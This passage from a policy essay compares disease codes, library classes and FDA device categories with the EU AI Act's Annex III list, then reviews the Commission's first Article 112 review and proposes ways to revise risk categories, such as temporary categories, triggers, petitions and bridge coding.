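| Old records | Keep their old codes; statisticians estimate the difference | Each library renumbers its books or lives with two systems | Earlier devices keep their codes | Article 7 has no procedure for them |

### A disease code in a month

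The WHO changes the International Classification of Diseases slowly so that people can compare death rates over time. Under the eleventh revision, in effect since 2022, details can change every year, but the categories that countries use for international statistics change only every five years.

A code for COVID-19 could not wait five years. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on December 31, 2019, and on January 31 the WHO's classification advisers gave the new disease the code U07.1. They could act quickly because the classification's tenth revision, which most countries then used, had reserved empty codes for emergencies. In March the WHO added U07.2 for patients diagnosed by a doctor without a positive test. Countries short of tests could then count suspected cases separately from confirmed ones.

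American hospitals started using U07.1, the code for COVID-19, on April 1, 2020. Before that, they had to combine a code for the patient's illness, such as pneumonia, with a residual code for "other coronavirus". A researcher looking for the earliest American patients therefore has to search a category that also includes other infections.

An AI register could also reserve empty codes, but it would still need to define any category it added. This would be harder than defining COVID-19, whose virus a laboratory can identify, because no test can settle whether a chatbot is a "companion".

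### Counting the same deaths twice

A new revision of the International Classification of Diseases can change death statistics even if people are dying of the same things as before. When the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose to about 44,500, from about 22,700 the year before.

To find out how much of the increase was real, government statisticians classified the same 1996 death certificates under both schemes, a method called bridge coding. The tenth revision assigned about 155 deaths to Alzheimer's disease for every 100 under the ninth, because it moved some deaths there from other kinds of dementia. The 1998 figure would therefore have been about 35,200 under the new rules (22,700 × 1.55), so the revision accounts for about 12,500 of the extra deaths. The other 9,300 may reflect, for example, an ageing population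 or doctors who were more willing to write "Alzheimer's" on a certificate.

### Rebuilding a library class

In the 1880s, Melvil Dewey promised libraries that his classification numbers would stay stable. His successors have mostly kept that promise, but they sometimes replace an entire class when it is too outdated.

Computing was fairly easy to move. It had been confined to 001.6, among books on knowledge in general, and in 1985 the Dewey editors gave it three unused sections, 004 to 006. Music was harder because its numbers were already in use. A draft of the new class appeared in 1980, and the editors adopted a new version in the 1989 edition. The number 785, which had covered both orchestral and chamber music, now covered only chamber music, and orchestral music moved to 784.

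A library that applied the new numbers only to new purchases would have symphonies in two places. Relabeling 8,000 music books and scores, at ten minutes each, would take one person about eight months.

Reusing a category's code for a new definition is a mistake, even though relabelling is easier in a database. Suppose code 12 in an AI register means "chatbots" until 2027 and "companion chatbots" afterwards. A chart of code 12 over time would show a sharp drop caused only by the narrower definition. Officials can easily avoid this by retiring the old code and issuing a new one.

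### A category that begins with one company

The FDA's De Novo route lets a company create the category for its own product. In February 2018 the agency used it to authorise ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that searches brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. The evidence included a study of 300 scans that compared the program with two neuroradiologists. The FDA then wrote rules for this type of software, which became the QAS category. Later makers of triage programs could use the ordinary 510(k) procedure.

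Whether companies ask for a new category depends partly on how the law treats products without one. US law puts a new kind of device in class III, the strictest, until the FDA classifies it, so the maker has a good reason to ask for a category and pay for the evidence. Under the AI Act, a use that nobody has listed carries no high-risk duties, so its provider has good reason to hope that the list stays as it is.

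The FDA's approach also has a drawback, because the first company's product and data shape the rules for all later competitors, and those rules may not suit a competitor's safer design.

### What the Commission can change, and when

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify a use in Annex III if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission considers factors such as how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes, and what harm it has caused or could cause.

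To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The second condition is sensible because if the rules work, companies will report few harms, and a use could look safe only because the law regulates it.

The European Commission makes these changes by delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add or modify the exceptions in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks.

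The Commission can't add a ninth area or ban a practice on its own, because both require new legislation. *Article 112 Evaluation and review* requires it to consider once a year whether the listed uses and the bans should change. Its first report on the area headings is due by August 2, 2028, and further reports are due every four years after that.

### The first yearly review

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review. The Commission published the result on May 20, 2026 and recommended no change to Annex III.

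The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) relies partly on opinion. Many member states thought it too early to change a list whose rules did not yet apply. A public consultation in summer 2025 drew 547 responses, and around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, extensions or areas. The Commission describes a "substantial number" of the others as satisfied with the list, but it included people who had skipped the question in that group.

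Officials also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, which collects mostly media reports. They set aside almost half as outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law, and about 10% as problems with regulated products such as medical devices. They also excluded hypothetical risks. About 30% remained for closer study, and roughly a third of those, about 380, probably concerned an area in Annex III. A "considerable number" of these fell within an area but didn't clearly match any listed use. Many of them involved political disinformation.

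The Commission chose to monitor several gaps, including car and home insurance, tenant screening, debt collection, and chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Its next assessment is due in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, discussed AI companions and agents as possible subjects for its advice.

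### Waiting for evidence that nobody has to collect

One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk. The Commission replied that some are already medical devices and that existing bans may cover the most harmful ones. Most of the rest don't match any use listed in Annex III. The Commission wants to monitor these chatbots and collect more evidence first, particularly after the high-risk rules take effect.

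Under this plan, the Commission will learn a lot about recruitment tools but very little about therapy chatbots, the product it wanted to monitor. When those rules take effect, they will not cover most therapy chatbots, because most are not on the list. Their providers will not have to register them as high-risk systems or report serious incidents under those rules.

Suppose an unlisted type of chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people a year. If journalists report one case in a hundred, the Commission will find ten and may conclude that the harm is rare. If providers had to report serious harm but noticed only a fifth of the cases, the Commission would have 200.

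The review of AI tutors has the same weakness. When asked about programs that personalise lessons for people studying on their own, the Commission said it had identified no incidents. But a tutor that gives girls easier exercises would be unlikely to make the news, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, points out that therapy chatbots have already caused documented deaths in Europe. Article 7 also lets the Commission consider potential harm, so it need not wait for a large number of victims. The list's eight areas may be a more serious obstacle than the evidence of harm. Emotional support doesn't clearly belong to any of them, although it could be argued to be an essential service. If it falls outside all eight, the Commission can't add it by delegated act, and new legislation would be needed.

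The Commission's caution is easier to defend for uses such as tenant screening, because it had only just drafted its guidelines and listing these uses would impose heavy duties. But the rules for Annex III now start in December 2027, so a review that waits for a full year of experience can't begin until December 2028. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the delay leaves people without safeguards for longer. The delay also postpones the evidence for the next revision.

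### A ban within a year

The procedure that looked slower on paper turned out to be faster. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. A European Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal", and the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

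Platform law could deal with X, but the AI Act's bans did not cover the image generator. They prohibited AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, and the generator had not manipulated the women in the pictures.

EU lawmakers happened to be amending the Act already. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, but the Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. In comments released by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The yearly review identified the same gap in May, two months after lawmakers had begun to fill it. The amendment became law in July, and the new bans took effect on December 2.

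This happened quickly because a bill was already under consideration, the victims were easy to identify and the pictures were shocking. Biased tenant screening has none of these advantages. If lawmakers act mainly after scandals, the list will come to reflect which harms make good news stories.

The amendment made several changes to the Act's lists:

- **Banned practices:** There are now ten instead of eight. The new ones cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts both in the highest penalty tier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.
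- **High-risk uses:** Lawmakers neither added nor removed any use in Annex III.
- **Regulated products:** They moved machinery within Annex I and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reason for the second change, which was that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk.
- **Codes for outside assessors:** A new Annex XIV lists types of AI system, so that each body that checks high-risk systems can state which types it is competent to assess.

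Annex XIV has a catch-all code for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model could also fit the code for generative AI, so assessors may disagree about where it belongs. These codes are much easier to revise than Annex III, because the Commission can add one in response to technical progress or new scientific evidence without comparing risks. This is reasonable, since the codes describe what assessors know and don't make any system high-risk.

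### Reading the entries under "Other"

Regulators could find missing categories sooner by counting what people file under "Other" and reading the descriptions. They might review these entries every six months, group similar ones, and publish the number in each group. This is worth doing because a residual category at least gives researchers a place to look, as it did for the records of American coronavirus patients in early 2020.

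Annex III has no "Other" category, so the EU would need to create one. It could require a short description of any AI system that helps make decisions about people in one of the eight areas but matches no listed use. If 3,000 companies each filed one description and an official spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. The companies would do most of the work. Some would file a listed use under "Other" to avoid heavier duties, so officials would need the power to move entries to the correct category.

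The official should look for severity as well as numbers, because a rare product can also be a very dangerous one.

### Triggers and petitions

A fixed trigger would open a review automatically, for instance when authorities receive 20 reports of serious harm from an unlisted use or when a product reaches five million European users. The yearly review is already triggered by the calendar, yet the Commission missed the first one by about nine months. A useful trigger therefore needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as a temporary duty to report incidents if there is no decision within six months.

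A numerical trigger should not create a permanent category by itself. Twenty reports may reflect a newspaper campaign, and a company near five million users could split its product into two brands to stay under the threshold. Fixed numbers also attract lobbying, because raising a threshold from five million to ten million may free a company from review. These problems seem acceptable if the trigger only starts an inquiry.

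Petitions would also let the people affected start a revision. Students helped begin the campaign against the heading "Illegal aliens", and women with HIV pressed for a better definition of AIDS. Both groups noticed a problem that the officials in charge had missed or tolerated. The AI Act lets people complain that a system breaks the rules, but Article 7 gives them no way to force a decision about a use that the rules omit.

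A regulator could promise to publish an answer within 90 days to any petition with, say, ten documented cases. It should ask for cases rather than signatures, since a large company can collect signatures from its customers. Even so, organised groups would have an advantage. The 409 organisations that answered the Commission's consultation included 150 companies, 93 associations, 56 civil society organisations and five consumer organisations. Petitions also can't help people who don't know that software rejected them.

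### Categories with an expiry date

A temporary category would address the evidence problem most directly. The Commission could put therapy chatbots on a provisional list for two years and require their providers only to register and report serious harm. It would then move them to Annex III, renew the category once, or let it lapse, and publish its reasons.

The WHO's emergency disease codes are a precedent. The agency gave hospitals a way to count COVID-19 deaths before it knew how many people the disease would kill. Similarly, regulators can reasonably require reporting on less evidence than they would need to require a product redesign.

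If 300 providers each spent €4,000 a year on registration and reports, the category would cost them €2.4 million over two years. Some of that money would be wasted if the chatbots proved harmless. Companies would lobby hard as the expiry date approached, and a category can also remain in place through inertia. Hospitals that use ICD-10 still record COVID-19 under its emergency code, though the disease has lasted too.

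The Commission probably couldn't do this under its present powers, because adding a use to Annex III brings the full set of high-risk duties. Lawmakers would have to create the lighter list. This seems the most worthwhile of the proposals here, because it would produce the evidence needed for each yearly review.

### Keeping old and new figures comparable

Whatever changes regulators make, they should classify a random sample of entries under both the old and new categories for at least a year. This practice, called bridge coding, would show how much of a rise in a category such as "companion chatbots" came from the new definition. It adds only modest work, since officials code only a sample and companies don't have to file twice.

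Old entries must contain enough information to be reclassified when the categories change. Statisticians could recode deaths from 1996 because the death certificates listed the illnesses in words. If an AI register recorded a product only as "customer service", a later official could not tell whether the product also gave emotional support. Registers should therefore keep a plain description of what each system does, what tools it can use and whom it affects.

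The EU has deleted providers' reasons from the public entries for exempt systems. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warns that this will make it harder to tell whether providers classify their systems correctly. The deletion will also make old entries harder to recode if the exceptions change.

### Companies can react to a category

The comparison with diseases and books is limited because companies can respond to how their products are classified. A company can redesign its product to leave a category, or keep the product and change the description. A virus doesn't change when the WHO gives it a code, and neither does a book when a librarian moves it. The closest medical parallel is upcoding, in which a hospital exaggerates a diagnosis, but that changes only the description of the patient's disease.

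This makes bridge coding less reliable for AI. Suppose officials recode last year's register and find that a new category would cover 1,000 products. After the rule takes effect, 400 companies remove the function that put them in the category, 200 keep it but describe it differently, and 400 register, so the register contains 400 entries instead of the expected 1,000. The first 400 companies may have made their products safer, which could be what lawmakers wanted, while the other 200 have only hidden theirs. Officials can't use the register to tell these two groups apart, so they would have to test some of the missing products.

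Mistakes also do more harm in law than in a WHO classification. A WHO code that nobody needs wastes a little of coders' time, but if the EU wrongly classifies a use of AI as high-risk, a small company may withdraw a useful product because it can't afford the paperwork. That is a good reason for lawmakers to give companies notice and a hearing before imposing the heaviest duties, but a much weaker reason to delay a simple duty to report deaths.

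Careful wording can make relabelling harder, as in the new ban on intimate images. The ban applies to a provider that intends its system to make such images. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator has to take reasonable technical steps to prevent these images, and writing "not for nude pictures" in its terms of service isn't enough.

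Lawmakers could extend the same approach to, for instance, any office assistant that readily ranks job applicants, unless its provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. This would be harder to apply, because a request to rank applicants can look like ordinary office work, whereas software can often recognise a request to undress someone in a photograph. The approach therefore suits harms that are visible in the output, and hiring will still need rules for the employer, who knows what the ranking is for.
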